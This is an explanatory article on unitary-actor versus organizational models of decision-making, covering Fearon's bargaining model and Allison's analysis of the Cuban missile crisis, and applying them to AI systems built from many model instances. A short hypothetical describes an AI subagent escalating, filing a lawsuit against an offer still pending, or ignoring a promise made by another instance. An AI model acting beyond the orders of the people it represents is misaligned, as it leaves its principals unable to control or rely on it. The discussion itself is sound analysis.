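# Unitary actor and organizational models of AI systems made of many instances

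## What a bargaining model assumes about its players

A unitary rational actor is a state, group or system that an analyst models as one player choosing the best means to a consistent set of goals. Sentences such as "France refused" or "the firm settled" treat many people as one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, usually models its players this way. Since the 1960s, foreign policy scholars have disputed how much this leaves out when the player is a government. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because a single AI system may consist of many copies of one model running at once and the software that connects them.

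Allison (1968), a political scientist, spelled out the assumption in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* in order to criticise it. It treats a nation as having one set of goals, equivalent to a single utility function (a rule that assigns a number to how good each outcome is). The nation perceives one set of alternatives, makes one estimate of the consequences of each, and picks the alternative whose consequences rank highest. Allison granted that the assumption is fruitful for many purposes, and others defend it even for very large groups.

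### A dispute over 100 units

Two sides, A and B, dispute 100 units of something both of them want, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B wins all of it with probability 0.4. Fighting costs each side the equivalent of 10 units, whoever wins. The value that each side can expect from a war is then:

- for A, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50
- for B, 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 − 10 = 30

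A will therefore accept any settlement that gives it 50 or more. B needs at least 30, so it will concede up to 70. The bargaining range, meaning the settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from 50 to 70 for A, though at each end point one side is indifferent. If they settle on 60 for A and 40 for B, each is 10 units better off than it expects to be after a war.

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the general form. If the stakes are put on a scale from 0 to 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the two sides' costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 20 units. A change in A's strength moves the range without closing it, so at p = 0.8 it would run from 70 to 90. The costs measure the pain of fighting relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares little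 about the territory has a high cost even if it expects to lose few soldiers.

War is a puzzle because the sides could have agreed beforehand on whatever division the fighting produces and kept the 20 units they lost by fighting. Both can expect to gain from war, A by 50 and B by 30, and still do better by settling at 60. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose such a wasteful option. Fearon needs only modest conditions for the result. There must be some true probability that A would win, neither side may have a taste for gambling, and the stakes must divide finely enough for a settlement to fall inside the range.

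He offers three answers to the puzzle. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose B has a weapon that A has never heard of, and rightly puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. B now wants at least 60 units. A still puts its own chance at 0.6 and wants at least 50, so together they want more than there is to divide. B could tell A about the weapon, but a weaker B would make the same claim to get a better deal, and the weapon may work less well once A knows about it.

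Fearon's second answer is the commitment problem, in which the sides agree about the odds and can both see a good deal, but at least one would have an incentive to break it. A commitment is a promise or threat that its maker will carry out even if it later prefers not to, and states usually have no court to enforce one. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if peace gives it at least 65. B, which has a 0.55 chance of winning if it strikes first, will concede no more than 55. Both sides would still do better with a split at 60 than with a war in which they attack together at the old odds, but each would have reason to attack as soon as the deal was signed. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out a lasting deal by themselves. He gives more weight to preventive war, in which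 one side fights while its chances are still good because the other is growing stronger and cannot commit to limiting its later demands.

The third answer is that the stakes may be indivisible, so that no available settlement falls inside the range. If nobody can split the 100 units, A gets either 100 or 0, and neither lies between 50 and 70. Fearon's example is the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He finds this answer "less compelling" than the other two, since states can usually pay each other off, link one issue to another, or draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In the example above, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and could expect 30 from fighting, so the lottery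 works only if the loser can bind itself to accept the result.

### One goal, one estimate, one trigger

Every step of this arithmetic treats A and B each as a single player. Fearon acknowledges this in his first footnote, where he says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, though cumbersome, name for his subject.

Suppose that, instead of holding the single figure of 0.6, A is a government whose general staff puts the chance of victory at 0.8 and whose foreign ministry puts it at 0.5. A should accept nothing below 70 on the general staff's estimate, but it should accept 40 on the ministry's. A has no minimum until somebody settles whose estimate counts, and B has to guess who that will be to work out how hard it can push.

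The model also gives each player a single set of goals. The calculation subtracts the 10 units of cost from the player's winnings, as if whoever gains from victory also bears the costs of fighting. Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. He thinks such cases are very important in practice but sets them aside. He also suspects that when an issue proves impossible to divide, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself, which means part of the explanation lies inside the player.

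The simple bargaining model also assumes that A fully controls whether it goes to war. If A settles for 60, nobody else within A can start the war anyway. If A promises not to attack, the same actor that made the promise must keep it. A bargaining model can represent an A that will want to break its promise next year, but the simple version cannot represent an A in which one office makes a promise and another, unaware of it, breaks it.

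Allison's alternatives begin from that omission. His case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States responded to the arrival of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Model I, the rational actor, explains the blockade as the choice of a single decision-maker that compared it with invasion, an air strike, diplomacy and doing nothing, and judged it best. Model II, the organizational process model, explains government action as the output of large organizations following their routines. Model III, the bureaucratic politics model, explains it as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power. The historian Barton Bernstein points out in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis calls Model II "organization behavior".

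Allison compared the three models to a spectator's theories about a game of chess. A spectator who sees only the moves would naturally assume that one person is making them in order to win. After several games, the spectator might instead suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players who share control of the pieces, want different things, and haggle over each move. Fearon's calculation belongs with the first theory.

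### An AI system at the bargaining table

AI systems already bargain on a small scale. In *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly about their reading with the company's model, Claude. Each employee was then represented by an agent running on Claude, which bargained with other people's agents. An agent here is a model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and checks the result. Because every employee had one agent, each side at least looked like one player. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also starts from two agents, called Alice and Bob. But a system that handles a large task may have many more parts.

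In a version of the example with a lawsuit instead of a war, two firms jointly own 100 units of computing capacity and disagree over how to divide it. The numbers are the same: firm A would win everything in court with probability 0.6, the case would cost each firm the equivalent of 10 units, and the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70. Firm A delegates the dispute to an AI system. One running copy of the model, the orchestrator, reads the firm's instructions and assigns parts of the job to five other copies. The first estimates the odds in court, the second estimates what the capacity is worth to the firm, the third drafts offers, the fourth exchanges messages with firm B's system, and the fifth prepares the lawsuit and can file it.

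All six run on the same **model weights**, the trained numbers that define an AI model. The weights do not change during the negotiation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the model on its own as stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one call to the next. Any record of the talks therefore has to be supplied to the model from outside.

Each of the six is an **instance**, one running copy of the model with its own instructions and working memory. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that instances sharing one specification still behave as distinct entities. They differ because each has its own **context**, the text it has in view, including its instructions and the record of its work so far. The instance that studied the court's past rulings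 may have thousands of pages of them in its context, while the one that drafts offers may have only the number 0.6 and a sentence of explanation. Context is also limited in length. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of a research system whose lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the plan might otherwise be lost.

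The five helpers are **subagents**, instances to which another instance has handed part of a task. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes them as agents with their own context, tools and instructions, under a coordinator. The **scaffold** is the software that gives a model tools and memory and connects it to other instances. Some engineers reserve the word "harness" for the part that runs the agent's loop, as Reid and colleagues do, while *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the two words as synonyms. The wider sense suits a negotiation, where it matters which instance can see and do what. Firm A's scaffold determines whether the fourth subagent's messages go straight to firm B or wait for the orchestrator's approval. It also gives only the fifth subagent the credentials to file a suit.

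Teams can be much larger than six instances. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave one another notes. Such teams are not yet typical in business. In industry consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that few organizations deliberately connect their agents, with coding tools the main exception. Anthropic's engineers report that a single agent often does better work than several subagents, and that some companies had given every department its own subagent, so that the system resembled the company's organization chart. Someone therefore chooses how many instances represent firm A, sometimes for reasons that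 have little to do with the negotiation.

When two such systems bargain, the obvious features of each system suggest different answers to whether it is one player. Firm A's six instances share their weights, but firm B may have rented the same model, and nobody would conclude that A and B are a single party. The agents on both sides of Anthropic's book market, for example, ran on Claude. The six instances all work for firm A, which suggests one player, but each has its own instructions and only some of the facts, which suggests six. If a player must be able to take the dispute to court, there may be only one among the six, and it is not the instance that talks to firm B.

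Whether firm A's system is one player or several matters first for commitment. Suppose the fourth subagent, on the orchestrator's orders, accepts 60 units and promises that firm A will not sue. If the system is one player, firm B needs to consider only whether that player will later want to break the promise. If it is several, firm B must also consider whether the promise reached the fifth subagent's context and whether anything in that subagent's instructions would make it honor the promise.

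Dividing a player into several instances also affects escalation, a step that makes a conflict more severe or widens it. A single player in firm A's position sues only if the offer is below 50. With six instances, one might sue because it relies on an old estimate or because its instructions include a deadline, even though an offer of 60 is awaiting a reply. The division could equally make escalation less likely. If the scaffold requires both the orchestrator and a second instance to approve any suit, one instance's mistake about the odds is no longer enough to start the case.

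## When a group can be treated as one player

Allison's Model I assumes that a government has goals, compares the consequences of its options and chooses the best one. An analyst using the model explains an act by reasoning backwards, assuming the government had a goal that the act served better than the alternatives and looking for that goal by imagining being in the government's place. Allison adds that, even without knowing the goal exactly, the analyst can expect a government to become less likely to choose an option as its expected consequences get worse, and more likely as they improve.

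### The missiles and the blockade

Before 1962 the Soviet Union had never stationed strategic nuclear weapons outside its territory. In September 1962 it assured the United States that it was sending only defensive arms to Cuba. In *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) ask what goal could have made secretly shipping nuclear missiles there worth the risk.

The defence of Cuba, which an American-backed force had tried to invade in 1961, fits badly as an explanation for the Soviet nuclear deployment. Soviet troops or a public treaty could have deterred an invasion, and short-range nuclear weapons would have been cheaper and harder to spot. The Soviet leadership had also approved a package of air-defence missiles, coastal missiles and troops for Cuba's protection on 12 April 1962, and it decided on the nuclear force only in late May. A test of American resolve fits badly too, because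 a handful of missiles would have been enough.

The missile power hypothesis fits better. The Soviet Union had only 20 missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, while the United States had at least 180 that could reach the Soviet Union. The next generation of Soviet missiles would not be ready before 1964. But the Soviet Union also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit American cities from Cuba. The ability to launch 40 of them from the island would have raised Soviet missile striking power against the United States by at least half. A fourth hypothesis ties the missiles to the dispute over Berlin.

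Bendor and Hammond (1992) point out in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that a weakness of this account is its search for a single winning goal. A rational actor can have many goals and trade them off. The Soviet leaders may have cared most about the nuclear balance and still counted Cuba's safety as a benefit, even though other measures would have protected Cuba better.

The same method can explain the American response. In the Model I account, President Kennedy's advisers compared six options. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place. Diplomacy would have taken time, during which the missiles would become ready to fire. A secret approach to Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have set American soldiers against about 20,000 Soviet ones. The Air Force could not promise that an air strike would destroy every missile,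 and a strike would have killed Russians and might have provoked retaliation against Berlin or Turkey. The blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island, but it was firm without being an attack. It left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. If there was a clash, it would be at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States was strongest.

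### Three defences

People who use Model I know that a government is not literally one person, but they usually argue that a theory can predict well even when its assumptions are false as descriptions. Davis, a political scientist, argues that theories built on such "as-if" assumptions can, under certain conditions, improve our understanding of international relations. Allison and Zelikow, for example, imagine an analyst from Mars who knows only the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals and assumes that each state wants to survive and avoid extreme coercion. They think this analyst would have considered Soviet missiles in Cuba more likely than American intelligence did.

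Ignoring a government's internal workings also lets the analyst focus on how governments interact. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with a small game in which the United States inspects Cuba closely or casually and the Soviet Union sends missiles or holds back. If the inspection is close, the Soviet Union does better to hold back. But if it holds back, the United States would rather save the expense of close inspection, and once inspection is casual, the Soviet Union does better to send missiles. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side's best strategy is to choose at random with the right odds. A government that looks erratic or divided may therefore be a single player making itself hard to predict. Allison's Model I contains no such interaction, and Bendor and Hammond conclude that its failures are weak evidence against unitary models in general.

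The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita offered a different defence in *The War Trap* (1981), arguing that one leader has to approve a war, however many people take part. Haney, Herzberg and Wilson (1992), in *Advice and Consent*, quote his claim that the leader's disapproval is enough to prevent war. If he is right, an analyst who knows the leader's goals and estimates can say when a state will not fight, whatever the other officials want.

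Crises strengthen this argument, because leaders who normally need the consent of others can take on more authority in an emergency. In October 1962 Kennedy gathered a small committee and told its members to set aside all other work. One of them recalled that they met as individuals "representing the President and not different departments", and secrecy kept their staffs out of the room. Allison chose the crisis partly because Model I should do best there, so if his other models could still add something, they would probably add more elsewhere.

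*Conflict among nations* (Snyder and Diesing, 1977) compares theories of bargaining, information processing and decision-making with the histories of sixteen crises over seventy-five years. Snyder and Diesing used simple two-state games, which treat each state as one player, to describe what was at stake in a crisis. They used the other theories to explain how governments read the situation and chose their moves, and they ended by revising and combining the theories. This result supports the unitary view as a first description of a crisis, but it gives little support for using that view alone.

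### What the assumption needs

These defences do not say when the assumption is safe. A group will act exactly as one player would if it meets three conditions:

- **Shared goals:** its members rank the possible outcomes in the same way, or some procedure turns their different rankings into one consistent ranking.
- **Pooled information:** everyone who acts for the group acts on everything that any member knows.
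- **Orders carried out:** the members do what the group has chosen, and do nothing in its name that it has not chosen.

Allison names the same conditions in describing the unitary decision-maker as "centrally controlled, completely informed, and value maximizing". A group can fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

### Three factions and a cycle

Suppose three factions of equal size in a government must choose between an air strike, a blockade and a deal. The factions' rankings of these options are invented, though each option had supporters during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

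| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Air strike | Blockade | Deal |
| Moderates | Blockade | Deal | Air strike |
| Dealers | Deal | Air strike | Blockade |

The dealers rank the blockade last because they think it risks a clash at sea while giving the other side time to finish its missiles. If there is no deal, they would rather act at once. Each faction's ranking is consistent.

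When they vote on two options at a time, the air strike beats the blockade with the votes of the hawks and the dealers, and the blockade beats the deal with the votes of the hawks and the moderates. A single player with those preferences would also prefer the strike to the deal. But the moderates and the dealers both prefer the deal to the strike, so the deal wins that vote and the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Strategy Bridge's *Social Choice* finds the same pattern among three people choosing between baseball, basketball and soccer.

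With a cycle like this, the order of voting decides the result. If the first vote is between strike and blockade, the strike wins and then loses to the deal. If the government starts with blockade against deal, it ends with the strike, and if it starts with deal against strike, it ends with the blockade. An opponent trying to learn what the government wants could therefore get three different answers, depending on who set the agenda. The government is also open to exploitation. Whichever option it has, a majority would give something up to switch to another, so three exchanges could bring it back to the option it started with, having given something up each time.

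Disagreement alone does not produce a cycle. If the dealers ranked the blockade above the air strike, so that all three factions saw the options as running from mild to harsh, the blockade would beat both other options. The government would then have a consistent ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it sets three conditions. The rule must give a consistent ranking whatever the members prefer. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two, so that opinions about a deal cannot change the order of strike and blockade. Arrow showed that only dictatorships, in which the group's preferences always follow those of one particular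 member, meet all three conditions. A group can avoid dictatorship by relaxing a condition, for example by relying on its members' disagreements being mild, or by using a points system in which a third option may affect the order of the other two.

Bueno de Mesquita drew on Arrow's reasoning to justify assuming a single leader. He argued that a nation acts with a consistent purpose only if one person dominates, because a group without consensus can have its agenda manipulated. But the leader he describes can only veto proposals, and so has less power than Arrow's dictator, who gets whatever he or she prefers.

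Haney and colleagues tested how much a veto helps the person who holds it. In each session, five volunteers at Indiana University played advisers and a sixth played the leader. The advisers voted on changes to a policy, which was a point on a two-dimensional map. The leader could accept or veto any change they passed and could end the meeting at any time. The experimenters assigned each player a point on the map, and players earned more the closer the final policy was to their own point.

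In one set-up the advisers' preferences cycled, so without a leader any policy could have been defeated. Over eight trials, leaders vetoed 60 of the 90 changes that the advisers passed. The final policies were closer to the leader's side of the map than to the opposing advisers' side, but none reached the leader's ideal point. Leaders could not make proposals, and in one trial seven of the leader's eight vetoes were of one proposal that the advisers kept bringing back. The experiment deliberately made things hard for leaders by placing their ideal points far from those of their advisers. Presidents usually appoint people who agree with them, which should bring the result closer to what a single player would choose.

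### One goal, several minds

A group whose members agree completely about goals is still not one player if they know different things. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of **teams**, which are groups of decision makers who share one goal but hold different information. They studied how to find the best rule for each member, where a rule says what to do for each thing the member might observe. They also studied which messages between members are worth sending.

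For example, two of firm A's subagents might each read half of firm B's records, looking for breaches of an earlier agreement. Each half contains a breach with probability 1/2, independently of the other. If there is a breach in either half, firm A wants to send exactly one notice of complaint. Sending two notices, or sending one when there is no breach, would look like a threat and end the talks. Both subagents want what firm A wants and can agree on a plan beforehand, but neither sees what the other finds.

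Four cases are equally likely: no breach, a breach in the first half only, a breach in the second half only, and a breach in both. If each subagent sends a notice whenever it finds a breach, the plan works in every case except the last, in which firm B gets two notices. If only the first subagent may send notices, the plan fails when the breach is in the second half only.

No plan works in all four cases. A subagent that finds nothing must stay silent, or the group will fail when there is no breach. A subagent that finds a breach must send a notice, or the group will fail when there is exactly one. But then both subagents send a notice when there are two breaches, and the group fails in that case. They can succeed at most three times in four, and tossing coins does not help. A single reader of both halves would succeed every time.

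The first subagent could close the whole gap by telling the second, in one short message, whether it has sent a notice. In the theory of teams, the value of that message is the gain from succeeding three times in four to succeeding every time, and the team should send it if that gain outweighs the burden of communicating. So a team does not always need to pool everything its members know. Working out which messages matter is harder when there are many members, their observations are unreliable and the situation keeps changing. Bendor and Hammond stress that these problems remain formidable even for perfectly rational members who agree about everything.

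Game theorists met the same difficulty in bridge, a card game where two partners win or lose together but each sees only their own hand. In the 1940s and 1950s they treated the partnership as one player who forgets. It is as if one person looked at North's cards, made a bid, and then moved to South's chair, remembering the bids but not North's cards. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) still models the bidding this way, with four seats and two teams.

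This is called **imperfect recall**. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that a player has imperfect recall if, when she makes a decision, she has forgotten information she held earlier, such as which way she turned at the start. Firm A's two subagents are equivalent to one reader who forgets the first half of the records and what he did about it before opening the second half, so he too would succeed at most three times in four.

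This still treats the group as one player but no longer assumes that the player has a single mind. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) provides a way to measure the difference. It describes a poker game in which two of three players collude, and models them as a coordinator who plays for both. A number, *k*, measures how unevenly the team's members share information. If *k* is 1, they all have the same information and the coordinator forgets nothing, which is the mathematical form of the pooled-information condition.

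Unshared information does not always hurt a team. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) gives an example with a fair three-sided die, numbered 0, 1 and 2. After the roll, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. If neither sees the roll, they can win two times in three by always matching. They do no better if Alice can tell a 2 from the other numbers, even if Bob also sees her choice. A single player with all of this information would still have to guess between 0 and 1, so the team does as well as one player would.

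Finding the best plan can be a serious obstacle. Gimbert and colleagues note that solving a game for one player with imperfect recall is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Fast methods do exist for a player who forgets nothing. An analyst who assumes that a team will act on its best possible plan therefore assumes that the team is able to find that plan, as well as that it has good will and a common goal.

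Better memory is also not always an advantage against an opponent. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) includes a game in which giving one player perfect recall leaves both players worse off. Extra information cannot hurt someone playing alone, so the harm must come from how the other player responds to it. The paper also notes that designers can make AI agents forget on purpose, while people find it hard to forget deliberately.

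### Whether orders are carried out

A group can agree on its goals, share all its information and still do something it did not choose. Bueno de Mesquita's argument depends heavily on this not happening, because a leader's disapproval is enough to prevent a war only if nobody can start one without the leader's approval. In Haney and colleagues' experiment this could not happen, because a computer applied the rules and the policy in force at the end was the one that counted. Governments have no such guarantee, and in 1962 some military units acted in ways that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered.

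If orders go wrong rarely and at random, an analyst can keep the unitary model and add a small chance of accident to each of the single player's moves. This doesn't work when the departures from orders follow a pattern, for instance when one part of the group regularly goes further than its orders allow, because the single player's goals cannot explain the pattern.

### Explaining anything after the fact

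Critics also complain that the unitary model can never be wrong, because any act looks rational once the analyst has picked a suitable goal. Allison and Zelikow agree and restate the point as a mock "Rationality Theorem": for any pattern of activity, an imaginative analyst can write down many sets of goals that it serves perfectly. They therefore demand independent evidence about what a government wanted, which options it saw and what it expected to follow. The dates of the Soviet decisions are evidence of this kind, and they count against the defence of Cuba as the motive for the nuclear missiles, however coherent that explanation is.

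The objection is also weaker if the analyst fixes the list of outcomes in advance. Suppose a government chose the strike over the blockade, the blockade over the deal and the deal over the strike, all in the same circumstances. No single ranking fits those choices. An analyst could keep the model by adding a new goal, such as a taste for variety, but would then need evidence that the government had that goal.

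Forecasts are a harder test than explanations, and on Cuba the method gave opposite answers. On 19 September 1962 American intelligence analysts, who had tried to see the matter as the Soviet government would, judged that it would not send nuclear missiles to Cuba, because the risk would be out of keeping with its past conduct. John McCone, the director of the CIA, reasoned that the Soviet Union would hardly install expensive air defences there unless it had missiles to protect. He was right about the missiles, but his inference was faulty, since the Soviet leadership had approved the air defences earlier to protect Cuba itself. The analysts and McCone both assumed a single rational opponent, but their forecasts depended mostly on their differing assumptions about how much risk it would accept and what the air defences were for.

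Allison tried a forecast of his own in 1968, during the Vietnam War. Under Model I, a state surrenders when the costs of fighting on exceed the benefits. In all five cases of surrender he had examined, the loser gave up later than that. He concluded that costs and benefits set a broad range within which a state may surrender, and that the timing depends on the organizations and officials inside the state.

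## Organizations that act by routine

Soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers do nearly all of a government's work, inside large organizations that had their own habits before the present problem arose. Allison's Model II starts from those habits. Allison calls the organizations "semi-feudal" and holds that leaders can disturb what the organizations do but cannot closely control it.

The account begins with a division of labour. No single office could manage all of foreign affairs, so in the United States the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department the armed forces and the CIA intelligence. Each needs some power to act in its own area, or nothing would get done. Each therefore largely decides for itself what to pay attention to and how to respond.

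People who spend their careers in one organization come to see problems as that organization does. Officers in the Air Force earn promotion through years of serving its mission alongside one another, so Allison finds the Air Force's constant search for new manned bombers predictable. He also says an organization's goals work more like a list of things to avoid than a ranking of outcomes. The Air Force, for example, protested loudly when President Kennedy's first defence budget gave it about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of the total. When goals conflict, an organization usually deals with them one at a time, as problems come up, which lets it avoid trading one off against another.

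Hundreds of people also need rehearsal to act together. Allison compares this to American football, where eleven players can't each do what they think best or wait for separate instructions. They run a play they have practised, and the quarterback only chooses which one. Allison calls a rehearsed set of procedures a "program", and the list of programs that an organization can perform its "repertoire". Routines work better than improvisation on average, but they can work badly in unusual cases. For example, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft and kept doing so during the Vietnam War, when they were more likely to be needed to support ground troops.

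Leaders can choose only from these repertoires. According to Allison, the Russian tsar could mobilize either his whole army or none of it in 1914, because his organizations had no working plan for anything in between. Allison therefore argues that the best guess about what a government will do tomorrow is what its organizations are doing today, with small changes. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the American naval commander there had received a war warning and news that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. A single rational player with that information would have moved the fleet out of the harbour and sent up air patrols, but on the day of the attack the Navy did what it had done the day before. Organizations usually learn slowly, and Allison expects a sharp change only after an undeniable failure.

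### Finding the missiles

Allison applied the model to the Cuban missile crisis before most of the records were open. The Cold War International History Project (2024) says that without those records "political science models rushed in where angels feared to tread". Bernstein thinks that even the 1999 edition of Allison's book fails to explain the crisis, and Bendor and Hammond want all three models substantially reformulated.

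One example that has lasted concerns the layout of Soviet missile sites. On 5 September 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, photographed anti-aircraft missile sites under construction in western Cuba. An intelligence officer, Colonel Wright, noticed that they formed a trapezoid like the sites that protected strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. A single player trying to hide its nuclear missiles should have changed the pattern. An analyst who saw the Soviet Union as a single player could therefore conclude that the sites protected something else, or that the Soviet leaders wanted the Americans to find the missiles. Model II's simpler explanation is that Soviet crews built in Cuba what they built at home. Wright made more progress than analysts who had focused on what the Soviet Union wanted, because he asked what Soviet units normally build.

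American routines then delayed the discovery. An agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but his report took the usual nine days to reach CIA headquarters. It arrived two days after the intelligence chiefs had judged that no such missiles would come. After China shot down a U-2 on 9 September, the committee that approved flights had also kept U-2s away from western Cuba, where the anti-aircraft missiles were almost ready to fire. The committee approved a flight there on 4 October, but the Air Force and the CIA argued for days about whose pilots should fly it, and no plane photographed the missiles until 14 October. A Soviet official who thought of the United States as one player might have taken the long gap in flights as a sign that the country did not much care.

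### The air strike that nobody planned

Most of Kennedy's advisers at first preferred an air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba, proposed as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airfields and the guns facing the American base at Guantánamo. It dismissed anything smaller because it listed the missiles as "mobile", meaning they might be gone when the bombers arrived. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy that he could promise no more than 90 percent success from a limited strike. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts looked again and found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days, after which the limited strike became an option.

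According to Allison, the Air Force had not studied a limited strike in detail when Kennedy chose the blockade. An outsider who saw the United States as a single actor would have assumed that it had weighed the strike and found the blockade better. Allison also calls Sweeney's estimate false, but that is harder to defend, because a strike could have missed missiles that no photograph had found, however slowly the others moved. Some advisers also objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, so Kennedy might have chosen the blockade even with a better estimate.

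### The Navy and the quarantine line

Allison's account of the blockade, which Kennedy called a quarantine, needs more correction. In the story he examined, the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line. But Allison noticed that on 26 October an American destroyer boarded a freighter, the *Marucla*, near the original line, 500 nautical miles from Cuba. He concluded that the Navy had not moved the line as ordered. He thought Kennedy probably had to let one or more Soviet ships through to gain the same delay.

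Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, checked this against declassified orders and the recollections of naval officers. Allison was right that the line stayed at 500 miles. The Navy moved it only on 30 October, after deciding that Cuban aircraft posed little threat, and Soviet ships were still stopping at the old distance a day later (Naval History and Heritage Command, *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*). But Kennedy probably never gave the order. The story comes from a memoir by his brother Robert, who also wrongly put the first line at 800 miles.

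Bouchard thinks it most likely that Kennedy asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to delay the first boardings. McNamara consulted the Navy, and they agreed to leave the quarantine line where it was and board no Soviet ship outside it. The White House plotted the positions of the Navy's ships on its own charts, so the Navy could not have secretly ignored an order. A tanker that Allison thought Kennedy had let through was already well inside the line when the quarantine began.

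Allison also repeats the story that the Soviet ships stopped dead on 24 October as they approached the American line. According to History News Network, the journalist Michael Dobbs used naval intelligence logs to show that the *Kimovsk* and another freighter had turned round the day before. Bouchard cites a CIA report that puts the turn at about noon on 23 October, hours before Kennedy signed the quarantine proclamation. Moscow had radioed its merchant fleet, and all sixteen freighters that the Americans suspected of carrying military cargo went back, so in this case the Soviet Union behaved much as a single player would.

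### Two planes on 27 October

On 27 October a Soviet missile destroyed a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers in Cuba decided to fire without an order from Moscow, and it was the kind of decision an air-defence unit exists to make. Treating the Soviet Union as a single actor would imply that Khrushchev had chosen to kill an American during the negotiations, and Bouchard reports that the incident did make Washington doubt whether he wanted a peaceful end to the crisis. Bouchard was writing before Soviet veterans discussed the matter openly, and could say only that the Kremlin may not have authorized the shot.

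Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory the same day after losing its way on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole, and both countries sent up fighters. A Soviet analyst looking for a purpose behind the intrusion could easily have concluded that the United States wanted a last look at its targets before a nuclear attack. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy about the flight but did nothing more.

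### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy had no standard way to tell a foreign submarine to surface, so McNamara had naval officers devise one on 23 October. American ships and planes would drop four or five small explosive charges, possibly with a coded sonar message. The United States announced the new signals to the world, but a submerged crew would understand them only if its own government passed them on. Bouchard found that some American commanders had not heard of them either, including two who helped hunt the submarine B-59. Another officer in that hunt grew frustrated and asked to drop full-size depth charges at a distance from the submarine as a stronger signal, but his superior refused.

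B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its exhausted batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard. In a talk published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, he recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still above, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

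The evidence for this is uneven. Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov, the only eyewitness to speak publicly about that exchange, described only what the captain might have done and left out his own part. In the Lawrence Journal-World's 2002 report *Papers*, Arkhipov tells Savitsky that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, has not been met. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes a vote among three officers. The accounts agree that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo and that Arkhipov helped stop him.

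On Ketov's account, Savitsky reasoned as if the United States were a single actor, so he took the planes firing around his submarine to mean that it had chosen war. If he had launched the torpedo, American leaders would likewise have had good reason to think that Khrushchev had chosen war.

### Warheads that the Americans never found

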